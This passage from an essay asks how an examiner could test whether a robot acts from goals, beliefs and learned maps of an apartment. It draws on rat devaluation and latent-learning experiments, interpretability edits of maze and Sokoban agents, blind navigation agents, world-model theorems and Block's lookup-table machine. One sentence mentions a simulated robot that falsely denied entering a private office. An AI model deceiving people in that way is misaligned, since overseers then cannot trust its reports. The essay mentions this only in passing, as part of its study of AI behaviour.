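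Some later methods have had more success at producing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* replaced the laboratory task with a phone game and found that longer training did produce habits. More engaged players stayed goal-directed more often, even though they got more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another. They have not yet shown that this inflexibility corresponds to people's habits in daily life. In the apartment test, then, an examiner can't tell from a robot's training time whether a goal controls its behaviour, and has to test that particular robot.

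### Breaking the link between action and outcome

While devaluation changes what the animal wants, contingency degradation changes what its action achieves, and so tests for the belief that the action brings the outcome. Suppose a rat gets food in half of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise. Pressing raises the chance of food by 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The experimenter then starts to deliver food in half of the other seconds too. Presses are still followed by food as often as before, but pressing now raises the chance of food by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A rat that presses because it believes that pressing brings food should gradually press less. A rat that presses from habit has no reason to press less if pairing presses with food is enough to maintain the habit.

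A harsher version, the omission schedule, delivers food only if the animal refrains. With the same numbers, the difference becomes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. In an experimental design that Nelson describes, rats pressed two levers for pellets and also received sugar solution from time to time, but pressing one of the levers delayed the sugar. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press the lever that delayed the sugar less often, but rats that had earned 360 on each did not.

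Animals can fail this test. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a light that signalled food. Pecking then began to cancel the food. Because the pigeon kept pecking, the light no longer predicted food, and the pigeon eventually stopped. Food then followed the light again, so the pigeon went back to pecking and lost the food again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had argued that an animal in such an experiment might rationally keep believing that its action brings food. In one study, chicks that approached a bowl still got food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to persuade them that approaching worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this does not explain the pigeon's cycle. The pigeon started pecking again after it had got food by not pecking, when a belief that pecking brings food should have been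 weakest.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about beliefs, because one can always change the assumptions around it. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, but they worry more that people attribute beliefs too readily, since explaining behaviour by beliefs is so natural that people may do it even for sunflowers turning to the light. Someone who claims that a robot's goal causes its behaviour should therefore say beforehand what result would count against the claim.

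The contingency test has weaknesses too. *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans* reports that a version of the test failed to reveal habits in people. A goal-directed animal may also carry on for a while after the rules change, because the action has worked in its long experience. The examiner therefore has to give the robot enough evidence of the change before treating its persistence as a sign that its behaviour is not goal-directed.

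### A two-by-two test for the robot

An examiner can combine the two conditions in one experiment. She varies the robot's goal by asking for a mug or a book, and varies its belief by letting it see the mug in the kitchen or in the study. The book is always in the bedroom, where the robot has seen it. Before each errand, she takes the robot back to the hall and removes the mug without the robot noticing. The apartment is then the same in every run, and only the request and what the robot has seen differ. She gives the robot 20 errands for each of the four combinations and counts how often it goes to the kitchen first.

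The table shows invented results for four robots.

| What drives the robot | Mug, seen in kitchen | Mug, seen in study | Book, mug seen in kitchen | Book, mug seen in study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The request alone | 19 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Where it saw the mug | 19 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| A fixed routine | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

All four robots do equally well on the ordinary apartment test in the first column, but their results differ in the other columns. When the robot driven by goal and belief is looking for the mug, moving the mug to the study reduces its trips to the kitchen from 19 in 20 runs to 2. When it is looking for the book, moving the mug does not reduce them. Its information about the mug matters only when its goal is the mug, as one would expect if goal and belief work together. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since 19 trips in 20 runs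 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 75% or more, and 2 trips with a rate of about 32% or less.

Robots are easier to test this way than rats. A rat that has learned where the food is can't unlearn it for the next condition, so psychologists use separate groups or balance the order of the tests. An examiner may be able to save the robot's memory and restore it before each run. She still has to vary conditions such as the starting position and the lighting, because 20 exact repeats could amount to one result counted 20 times.

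The pattern 19, 2, 1, 1 does not rule out some other explanations. The word "book" might send the robot to any bedroom, because people often keep books there. The examiner can test this by putting the book in the kitchen on some runs and seeing whether the robot goes there. The rule "go to the room where you last saw the thing just named" is harder to exclude, because it produces the whole pattern and also sends the robot to the kitchen for the moved book. A robot that follows this rule has information about where things are, but it need not represent the outcome, a mug on the desk.

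Outcome devaluation can help show whether a goal causes the robot's behaviour. Suppose the examiner repeatedly asks for "something to drink from", and the robot always brings the blue mug from the kitchen, although it has also seen a glass in the study. In the living room, she then pours water into the mug, and the robot sees it leak onto the table. She returns the mug to the kitchen while the robot watches, takes the robot to the hall and repeats the request. A robot that represents the outcome, a drink the examiner can have at her desk, should go to the study for the glass on its first trip. In the control runs, a vase leaks instead, just as the control rats in 1981 fell ill after the free food, so the robot sees the same amount of spilled water but has no new reason to avoid the mug.

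She can also degrade the contingency between going to the kitchen and getting a mug. An assistant brings a mug to the desk whenever the robot stays out of the kitchen for five minutes, and takes it away if the robot goes in. After seeing this happen several times, a robot that wants a mug on the desk should stay in the hall, while one that obeys the stubborn rule will go to the kitchen as soon as it hears "mug". A programmer as far-sighted as Sloman's could still write rules to cover the leak and the assistant, but with each new test the robot passes, the idea that it represents outcomes becomes a better explanation than a longer list of rules.

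### Agents as systems that adapt

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues use a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. A ball isn't an agent, because it would roll downhill whatever that led to. A robot that was an agent would stop using the kitchen door to fetch mugs if it found out that the door now led to the bathroom.

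Kenton and colleagues use causal diagrams with two kinds of variable. Some stand for what happens, such as which door the robot takes and whether a mug ends up on the desk. Others stand for mechanisms, meaning how each of these depends on the rest. A researcher changes how the door taken affects whether the mug ends up on the desk, and the choice of door is a decision if the mechanism behind that choice changes in response.

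The diagrams also help to separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the examiner thanks the robot whenever a mug reaches the desk. The robot may want the mug on the desk, or it may want the thanks. The examiner stops making her thanks depend on the mug, and then moves the mugs to another room. If the robot knows about both changes and still alters its route to get a mug to the desk, then the mug on the desk was a goal in itself. If it stops fetching mugs, the mug was probably a means to the thanks.

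Whether something counts as an agent on this definition depends on where one draws its boundaries. Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that its "heat" signal turns on the air conditioning. The thermostat still sends the signal when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone does not adapt. But its makers would have designed it differently if they had known that the signal would cool the room, so the makers and the thermostat together do adapt. Likewise, if the mugs had been elsewhere during a robot's training, the training would have produced a different routine, even if the finished robot could never change that routine. The apartment test is about the finished robot, so the examiner has to change the effects of its actions after training.

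### Changing a goal from the inside

All of these experiments change the goal from outside, through requests or through what the robot sees. Nelson describes experiments that intervened in the brains of rats that had practised so long that they ignored devaluation. When researchers temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the rats became sensitive to the value of the food again. Apparently the rats still knew what pressing led to, but this region had kept that knowledge from guiding their behaviour, which researchers could not have discovered just by watching them press.

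Researchers can make much more precise changes in an artificial network, because they can read and set any number in it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Ulisse Mini and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that moves a mouse through a maze containing cheese. The network came from the same project as the agents that ran past the coin. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

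One layer of the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers found that 11 of the channels had high values at the position of the cheese. They then raised a value at a different position in one of these channels, without changing the picture of the maze. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers could send the mouse to the new position. This gave only partial control over the mouse, and it worked less well for positions far from the mouse's usual route to the top right corner. The mouse's habit of going to that corner evidently had other causes in the network.

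*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Bush and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Nobody had programmed the agent to plan. For each square of the eight-by-eight board, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read from the network's activity the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which a box on it would next be pushed. Together these readings formed a route that the network had computed before the agent took it.

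A classifier can decode information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's activity. On levels with a short route and a longer one, they strengthened the pattern for the long route and weakened the pattern for the short one. The agent generally took the long route. Edits in random directions had this effect much less often. The decoded plans therefore affected the agent's moves. But the edits changed its route, not its goal, which was still to get the boxes onto the marked squares. A similar edit to the apartment robot would make it go through the living room to fetch the same mug.

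Bear Häon and colleagues (2025) applied such edits to robots in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. These models take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements for a robot. The researchers searched two of them, OpenVLA and π0, for units whose output pointed towards related words, such as words for speed or direction. They then held groups of these units at a fixed level while the robot worked. This changed how the robots moved, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, without retraining either model. The result shows that an internal state with a recognisable meaning can affect a robot's movements. But it is weaker evidence about goals than the maze experiment, because a robot that moves faster or lifts its arm higher may still be fetching the same thing.

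Edits can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether a state is a goal. When Arghal and colleagues edited their language model's map, the edit had an effect only if they changed every layer at once. If a network stores the same information in several places, changing one copy may do nothing because the others make up for it. A failed edit is therefore ambiguous, as is a rat's continued pressing when the experimenter has forgotten to let it taste the sugar.

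### Pushing the robot

A successful edit may redirect the robot without changing its goal. If the examiner grabbed the robot by the shoulders and turned it towards the study, it would go there too, but she wouldn't have given it a new goal. An edit might do the same by strengthening the signal for "turn left". It would then violate Woodward's condition, because it would affect the route directly rather than through the goal.

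Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a less obvious version of the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). An edit usually changes a pattern spread over many units. One part of the pattern might vary with the goal but have no effect on behaviour, while another part could affect behaviour but normally stay the same whatever the goal is. Editing the whole pattern would change the behaviour, and the pattern would also seem to represent the goal, even though the network never normally uses it to choose an action. The edit would have activated a pathway that is normally inactive, and the researchers would have mistaken it for the one the network normally uses.

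One precaution is to use states that the network produces by itself. The examiner records the robot's internal activity when she asks for a book, then copies the part that supposedly holds the goal into a run where she asked for a mug. This makes extreme values less likely, though a natural state in an unnatural combination can still cause the problem Makelov and colleagues described. She should also copy in the same part from another run where she asked for a mug, perhaps with a different starting point. If that part holds only the goal, the copy should make no difference. Mini and colleagues did a similar check in the maze. Replacing the activity of the 11 channels with activity from another maze had less effect when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

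The best evidence would come from how a robot fetching a mug behaves after the internal state for fetching the book is copied into it. It should go to the bedroom or the study, depending on where it last saw the book. If the bedroom door is shut, it should look for another way in. It should stop once the book is on the desk, and it should still avoid the furniture and remember where the mug is. A signal for "turn left" could explain one of these trips, but it could not explain why the robot turns left or right depending on where it last saw the book.

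The examiner should also block the state that supposedly holds the goal. If the robot still fetches the book on request, either the robot is using another copy of it or she has found the wrong state. If the robot wanders around without fetching anything, she has better evidence that the state is needed, provided that blocking an equally large but unrelated part of the network impairs the robot less.

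If a robot passed all these tests, the examiner could change its internal state to send it after a different object, and the robot would use whatever it knew about that object's location. Some philosophers would still say that only the circuitry causes the behaviour, and that what the state is about has no effect. But that objection applies equally to people and their brains, and it does not count against the second premise, which only requires the behaviour to change when the goal does.

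## Showing that the robot has beliefs about the apartment

Even if the examiner has shown that the robot's goal sends it to the kitchen, the robot still needs some way to find it. According to the third premise, Belief, the robot relies on information about the apartment and makes mistakes when that information is wrong. The two main alternatives are that it is reacting to a cue, such as the hum of the fridge, or that it is replaying a memorised route.

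The robot responds to a cue only while it can detect the cue, and always in the same way. A memorised route is a list of movements, such as "forward four metres, turn left". It contains some information about the apartment, but the robot can use that information only for that one trip.

A belief is more flexible. It can be false and still guide action, and it can serve several goals. A robot that believes the kitchen is at the end of the hall can use that belief to fetch a mug, take out the rubbish or keep away from a wet floor. A belief also combines with other beliefs. Suppose the robot sees someone put the mug in a blue box, and later sees someone carry the closed box to the bedroom. If it combines these observations, it will look for the mug in the bedroom, where it has never seen a mug. If it instead followed the rule "go to the room where you last saw the thing just named", which was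 hard to rule out in the experiments on goals, it would go to the wrong room.

### Shortcuts, detours, new goals and a moved mug

An examiner can use these differences to design tests. The table shows what three robots would do after each has fetched a mug from the kitchen several times, always starting from the hall.

| Test | Robot that follows the fridge's hum | Robot that replays its route | Robot that uses a map |
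|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: it starts in the bedroom | Reaches the kitchen if it can hear the fridge | Repeats the old turns and gets lost | Takes the shortest way to the kitchen |
| Detour: the door from the hall to the kitchen is shut | Stays at the door | Stays at the door | Goes round through the living room |
| New goal: the examiner asks for a charger it passed in the living room | Goes to the kitchen | Goes to the kitchen | Goes to the living room |
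| Moved mug: someone secretly moves the mug to the study | Goes to the kitchen | Goes to the kitchen | Goes to the kitchen |

In the shortcut test, the robot must start where it can't see the kitchen, or it could just steer towards it. In the detour test, the detour should first lead away from the fridge, so that the robot can't find its way by following the hum. The robot also shouldn't have practised the detour, because then it might have memorised two routes.

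The moved mug is a false-belief test. Psychologists use such tests to find out whether a child understands that someone else is mistaken, but here the mistaken belief is the robot's own. The examiner learns very little from this run alone, because all three robots go to the kitchen. A second run is needed in which each robot watches someone move the mug. Only the robot with the map should then go to the study. The two-by-two test of goal and belief uses the same contrast.

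She should also watch what the robot does after it finds the shelf empty. A robot with a belief should revise it and not return to the same shelf on the next errand. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let current language models explore simulated rooms, then moved or turned some of the objects and let the models look again. The models tended to stick to the old positions even after observing the new ones, especially when they worked from images, a problem the paper calls belief inertia. A robot with severe belief inertia might go back to the kitchen after watching someone carry the mug to the study, and so look as if it were replaying a route. The detour and the new goal would help her distinguish an outdated map from a replayed route, because a robot with an outdated map can still find another way to the wrong room.

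### Rats that learned without food

The examiner's question about the bedroom window tests whether the robot learned something its errand didn't require. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik investigated a similar question in rats. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze daily. According to *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, one group received food throughout, one received none, and one received none until day 11.

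The rats that always found food at the end of the maze made steadily fewer errors, while those that never found food kept making many. The rats that first found food on day 11 had also made many errors until then. Their errors dropped sharply on day 12, as shown in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure of the results, and they soon did at least as well as the rats that had found food from the start. One meal could hardly have taught them the whole maze. Tolman concluded that they had formed a cognitive map of the maze during the earlier days, and that the food gave them a reason to use the map. He called this latent learning because the rats' behaviour had not shown what they had learned.

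One objection is that food was not the only possible reward in the maze. The rats may have found it a relief to reach the end, and exploring may have been rewarding too. A second Macmillan figure on latent learning shows that the rats that never got food improved slightly over 17 days. These small rewards could have strengthened the right turns a little each day, and the food might then have made the rats keener to make the turns they had already practised. If so, the rats learned habits without food rather than a map of the maze.

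The experiment can't rule this out, because the food was always in the same place. A rat that had learned which way to turn at each junction would have improved on day 12 just as much as a rat with a map. But on either reading, the rats had learned more than they showed. An examiner therefore shouldn't conclude that a robot knows nothing about the bedroom just because it never goes there.

An experimenter could use two copies of the robot. One wanders around this apartment without an errand, and the other spends the same time in a different apartment. She then puts each copy in the bedroom of this apartment and asks for a mug. If the copy that explored this apartment does better on its first trip, it must have learned something about the apartment before it had a use for that knowledge. Starting both in the bedroom makes a memorised route from the hall much less useful.

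### Agents that navigated blind

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) asked whether software agents would develop maps without being designed to. The agents had no camera or sense of touch. They sensed only their own movement and were given the goal's position relative to their starting point, such as five metres north and two metres west. They could move forward 25 cm, turn by ten degrees or stop. The researchers trained them in virtual copies of real houses, rewarding them for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, then tested them in different houses.

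The blind agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 95.1% of the test runs, about as often as an agent with a depth camera. Their routes were less direct. They scored 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for the sighted agent, on a measure that combines success with route length, where 100% means always reaching the goal by the shortest route. The blind agents mostly followed walls. They had no collision sensor, but a simple classifier could tell from their memory, with 98% accuracy, whether they had just bumped into something.

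The agents could not have memorised routes through the test houses. To show what memorising looks like, the researchers also trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. It learned the shortest routes and succeeded every time in that house, but failed every time in new ones.

The agents that learned to cope with new houses relied on memory. When the researchers limited them to their latest observation, they almost never reached the goal. Longer memory improved their performance up to about a thousand steps, or some 89 metres of travel. To see what the memory contained, the researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from it. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the drawn and real free space overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent that had followed the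 same path. The plans were rough, and the drawing network had also learned what houses are usually like. When an agent had walked along one wall, the network tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor.

A memory transplant gave better evidence, because it tested whether the memory could guide movement. After an agent had reached its goal, the researchers gave its final memory to a second agent, which started from the same point and had the same goal. The second agent left out the first one's wrong turns and took shortcuts through places the first one had never been. It scored 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained agent, scored about 13 points lower. The transplanted memory was just as useful for going back from the goal to the start, which would be surprising if it held only a list of the turns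 on the way out.

However, the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories. The transplant therefore shows that the first agent's memory contained information that could guide an agent, but not that the first agent used it in the same way. Shortening the first agent's memory showed that this agent used something from hundreds of steps earlier, though not necessarily a map.

Two further results are less encouraging for the apartment test. The agents tended to forget loops in their path that had not helped them reach the goal. A robot with a memory like this might fetch the mug efficiently but forget the bedroom it had looked into on the way, and so fail the question about the window. And when the researchers tried to draw floor plans from the memories of agents with depth cameras, they found no conclusive evidence of maps. They suspect that sight gives an agent easier ways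 to solve the task, so it has less need to build a map. The apartment robot has cameras, so its examiner can't assume that it has a map just because the blind agents did.

### Does a capable agent need a world model?

A world model is an internal representation of the surroundings that predicts the results of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can reach enough different goals must have learned one. Researchers can recover the model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

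The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it never chooses at random. Each goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the hall, then the kitchen, then the desk, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

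To recover the model, Richens and colleagues offer the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky kitchen door opens in 70% of attempts, and the robot will push it ten times. The examiner lets the robot choose between pressing a red button first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most six times, and pressing a blue button first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than six times. The door will open more than six times with probability 0.65, so a capable robot presses blue. If she raises the threshold to seven, the probability of exceeding it falls to 0.38, and the robot presses red. She can infer from where the robot switches that it treats the door as opening about 65% or 70% of the time. By doing the same for every other action in every state, she could recover a complete model of what each action leads to in each state.

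If *p* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the recovered probability is wrong by at most √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). With *p* = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, that is about 0.07. This maximum error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable (smaller δ) or can handle longer sequences (larger *n*). But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the probability recovered from the same agent could be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true value. So even a very capable agent may know little about rare events.

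The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that one can learn nothing about the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent performs perfectly. They also tested their method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because they failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

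The theorem doesn't settle the third premise, for several reasons. The robot starts without knowing the apartment, so it can't meet the theorem's condition when it arrives. It might meet the condition after exploring, but an errand and a few follow-up requests would not establish that, because the theorem requires success at a large set of goals with many steps. Robots also don't see the whole apartment at once. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) ext
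ends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose at random, provided δ is below one half. But the extended result defines goals by what is really the case, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if goals were instead defined by what the agent observes, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations.

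The more important gap is that a robot can contain a model without using it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the model exists in the agent's policy, and that they make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows. A robot built by Sloman's far-sighted programmer, with a stored list of the best action for every goal and situation, would meet the theorem's conditions, so an examiner could recover a model of the apartment from its choices. But no single record of where the kitchen is would guide all its trips there. The theorem gives good reason to expect a very capable robot to have information about its surroundings, but it can't show that the robot has beliefs by the causal criterion.

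### Good directions and a bad map

The theorem also leaves open how much a less capable agent knows. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that an agent can do very well at a task and still fail tests of whether its world model is coherent. They trained networks on sequences of turns from Manhattan taxi journeys, each preceded by the pickup point and destination. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers varied the street lengths, and another from random wandering. The networks then had to give directions between new pairs of places.

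The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of the new pairs. But Vafa and colleagues pointed out that getting the next turn right is a weak test. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold a thousand discs. A program that picked columns at random would almost always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full. Similarly, a robot that doesn't bump into walls may know very little about an apartment that is mostly open floor.

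Their stronger test compared two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. A perfect map would score 1; the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The researchers then reconstructed a street map from the random-wandering network's directions. The map included streets running in impossible directions and others that would have needed bridges over neighbouring streets. A map reconstructed from real directions, with errors added at the same rate, was much closer to Manhattan's, so random errors could not explain the result.

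Some of the networks produced far fewer valid journeys when they had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the share of valid journeys from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% it fell to 6%. But the network trained on random wandering still produced valid journeys 51% of the time when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

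In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Peter Chang and others trained a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. They then examined what it had learned about the forces that produce those paths. Its force predictions implied a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

An agent with a good map may still take a bad detour because it has lost track of where it is, so these results may not show that success can rest on an incoherent model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random wandering and found that its bad detours mostly happened for this reason. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with great accuracy. When they edited that activity to represent a different intersection, one move away from the destination, the network made the right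 move from the new position in 93% of 200 tests. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it did so only 8% of the time.

Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the errors to the way the network stores its map, which represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On long journeys, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can take over. The network then makes a turn that is legal at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Many of the remaining mix-ups are harmless because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns.

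The reply does not work for the other two networks. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current intersection for only 12.7% of intersections, against 99.6% in the one trained on random wandering. So the network that was so good at finding shortest routes did seem to have a poor map. But it had something like a compass pointing towards the destination, which helps to explain how it found those routes.

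If the apartment robot fails a detour, an examiner can test whether it had lost its place without inspecting its internals. She can carry it to the desk, tell it where it is and ask it to try again. If it now goes round through the living room, its map was probably fine and it had lost its place. If it still fails, the map may be missing the connection between the rooms, or the robot may be unable to plan with it. A successful detour is therefore stronger evidence for the third premise than a failed one is against it.

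### Questions about what the robot found

The examiner can also ask the robot what it knows. In the Embodied Question Answering task (2018), the agent gets its question before it starts to look. The OpenEQA benchmark (2024) uses open-ended questions and scans of real buildings. *EXCALIBUR* (2023), by Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues, is closer to the apartment test because the agent gets the questions after it has explored.

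In EXCALIBUR, an agent with a robotic arm spends 2,500 steps exploring a simulated house without knowing what questions it will be asked. It can open cupboards and pick things up, which lets it estimate their weight. It then answers 20 questions, such as whether a pot is lighter than the laptop in the living room. Knowing the questions, it goes back into the house and then answers them again. The second visit tests whether it can recognise what it doesn't know and find the answers. A combined score gives less credit for improvements that take longer.

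Zhu and colleagues tried to stop agents from answering without looking. In the original simulated houses, many objects of the same type had the same weight, so an agent could memorize whether cups are heavier than bowls. The researchers varied the objects' weights and sizes at random to prevent this. They also worked out the answer to each question in every house and dropped questions whose answers were too predictable. In one of their examples, the answer to "Is there a plate on the table?" is "yes" in 94% of houses. Finally, they trained a model to answer from the text of the questions alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in a set of hand-designed houses.

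| Who answered | After exploring | After the second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Text-only model | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Best agent | 53.5% | 56.3% |
| People relying on memory | 63.6% | 87.1% |
| People with a video of their visit | 81.3% | 94.3% |

The best agent got 53.5%, while the text-only model, which had never entered the house, got 49.2%. Exploring therefore gained the agent less than one extra correct answer per 20 questions. People explored through a virtual reality headset. They did better with the video, which shows that they had forgotten a lot, but they made much better use of the second visit than the agent did, taking about 760 steps to its 210.

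Models have improved since then, but exploring is still hard for them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues in early 2026, models answered questions about the layout of several simulated rooms, for example by predicting what they would see from a certain position. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% when it worked from a record of someone else's exploration, but only 46.0% when it had to explore by itself. The score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell less, from 60.5% to 57.3%. Simple scripted explorers covered the rooms in about nine steps, while the models needed at least 14 and didn't end up with a better picture of the rooms. Both models now have successors. The scores aren't comparable with those from EXCALIBUR, because the questions are different.

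An examiner can easily get a text-only baseline for the apartment by asking the robot all her questions at the front door, before it goes in. If it already says that the bedroom has a window, she learns almost nothing from hearing the same answer after the visit. Her best questions are those that the robot gets wrong at the door and right afterwards.

Oddly arranged rooms make such questions easy to find. She could prepare two apartments that differ in only ten details. One has the usual arrangement, with mugs in the kitchen and a window in the bedroom, and the other has mugs in the bathroom and a bedroom with no window. She asks the same ten yes-or-no questions about these details in both. A robot that always gives the answer that is right for most homes gets 10 out of 20. To get close to 20, it has to notice how the odd apartment differs.

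If the examiner can copy the robot's memory, she can also load the memory of the odd apartment into a robot standing in the ordinary one. If the robot's answers come from what it learned on its visit, it should say that the bedroom has no window and look for mugs in the bathroom. These mistakes would be good evidence for the third premise, because they match the information she changed.

She should also ask about the same fact in different ways. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved every puzzle in which the clues determined where everyone sat. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave conflicting answers about what could still be true, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. If a robot likewise says that the desk is to the left of the sofa but denies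 that the sofa is to the right of the desk, its correct answers may not come from a single map.

### When the answers and the actions disagree

Suppose the robot says the mug is in the study but walks to the kitchen to get it. The examiner should start with the simplest explanations. The robot may have misheard the question, or it may be lost and think it is walking to the study, which she can check by asking it where it is. It may also have said something false despite having the information to correct it, like the simulated robot that denied entering the private office.

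If none of these explains the disagreement and it keeps happening, the robot probably stores the mug's position in two places, one that it uses to answer questions and one that it uses to move around. The third premise is about what the robot's actions depend on, so she should judge that premise by the trips to the kitchen. A map that a robot draws on request is also one of its answers. Zhang and colleagues asked their models to write out such maps at every step, and describe this as a direct window into the models' beliefs. But if the robot draws the mug in the study and goes to the kitchen, the map doesn't show the information that guides its search.

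One might object that answering is also an action. If the robot has the goal of informing the examiner, the record that supplies its answers guides that action and so seems to count as a belief too. The robot would then have two contradictory beliefs about the mug. People sometimes have contradictory beliefs, but they can usually drop one when someone points out the conflict. To give the robot the same chance, the examiner shows it the empty shelf in the kitchen, reminds it of what it said and asks for the mug again. If it goes to the study, the record that supplies its answers can also guide where it goes, so the two records are at least connected. If it agrees that the mug is in the study but goes to the kitchen again, she has found information that the robot can talk about but can't use to fetch a mug.

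## What counts as a new place and as learning from scratch

A robot could have accurate beliefs about an apartment without having learned anything there. Its makers might have loaded a floor plan beforehand, or it might be relying on what most apartments are like. The fourth premise, Learning, requires the robot to have acquired its information during the visit, so the test uses an apartment it has never entered. But this precaution doesn't exclude every kind of prior knowledge, and one philosopher has described a machine for which no apartment would be new.

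### A reply for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. A large team first lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly, and the machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence from it. When she replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block said that the machine nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

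Sloman's far-sighted programmer stored answers only to the questions that examiners were going to ask, but Block's team stores answers to every question they could have asked. Block argued that the same method could control a robot. If its cameras produce images with a fixed number of pixels, it can receive only finitely many sequences of images in an hour, so a team could in principle store a movement for each. Such a robot would fetch the mug, take another route when the kitchen door was shut and answer the question about the bedroom window.

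This robot fails in an unforeseen apartment only if its table has gaps. Suppose the team covered ten thousand apartments and the examiner picks a different one. The camera sequence then matches no entry, so the robot has nothing to do or say. Block considered a similar objection about conversation, that a machine with last year's strings could not discuss the latest news. He answered that an intelligent person may not know the news either, and that the team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. That answer doesn't work in the apartment, because the robot has just been in the bedroom and has no such excuse for not knowing about the window.

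If the table is complete, no apartment is unforeseen. The robot even meets the fourth premise in a weak sense, because what its cameras pick up in the bedroom determines which entries still match. It says "yes" after seeing a window and "no" after seeing a blank wall, so its answer does use information from the apartment. But the programmers had already worked out what the robot should say and do after every possible walk, so the robot had nothing left to work out. Block compares such a machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and so plays brilliantly without working out any moves himself.

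### How fast the table grows

Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The team could save work by writing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but her 50 sentences would still allow 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

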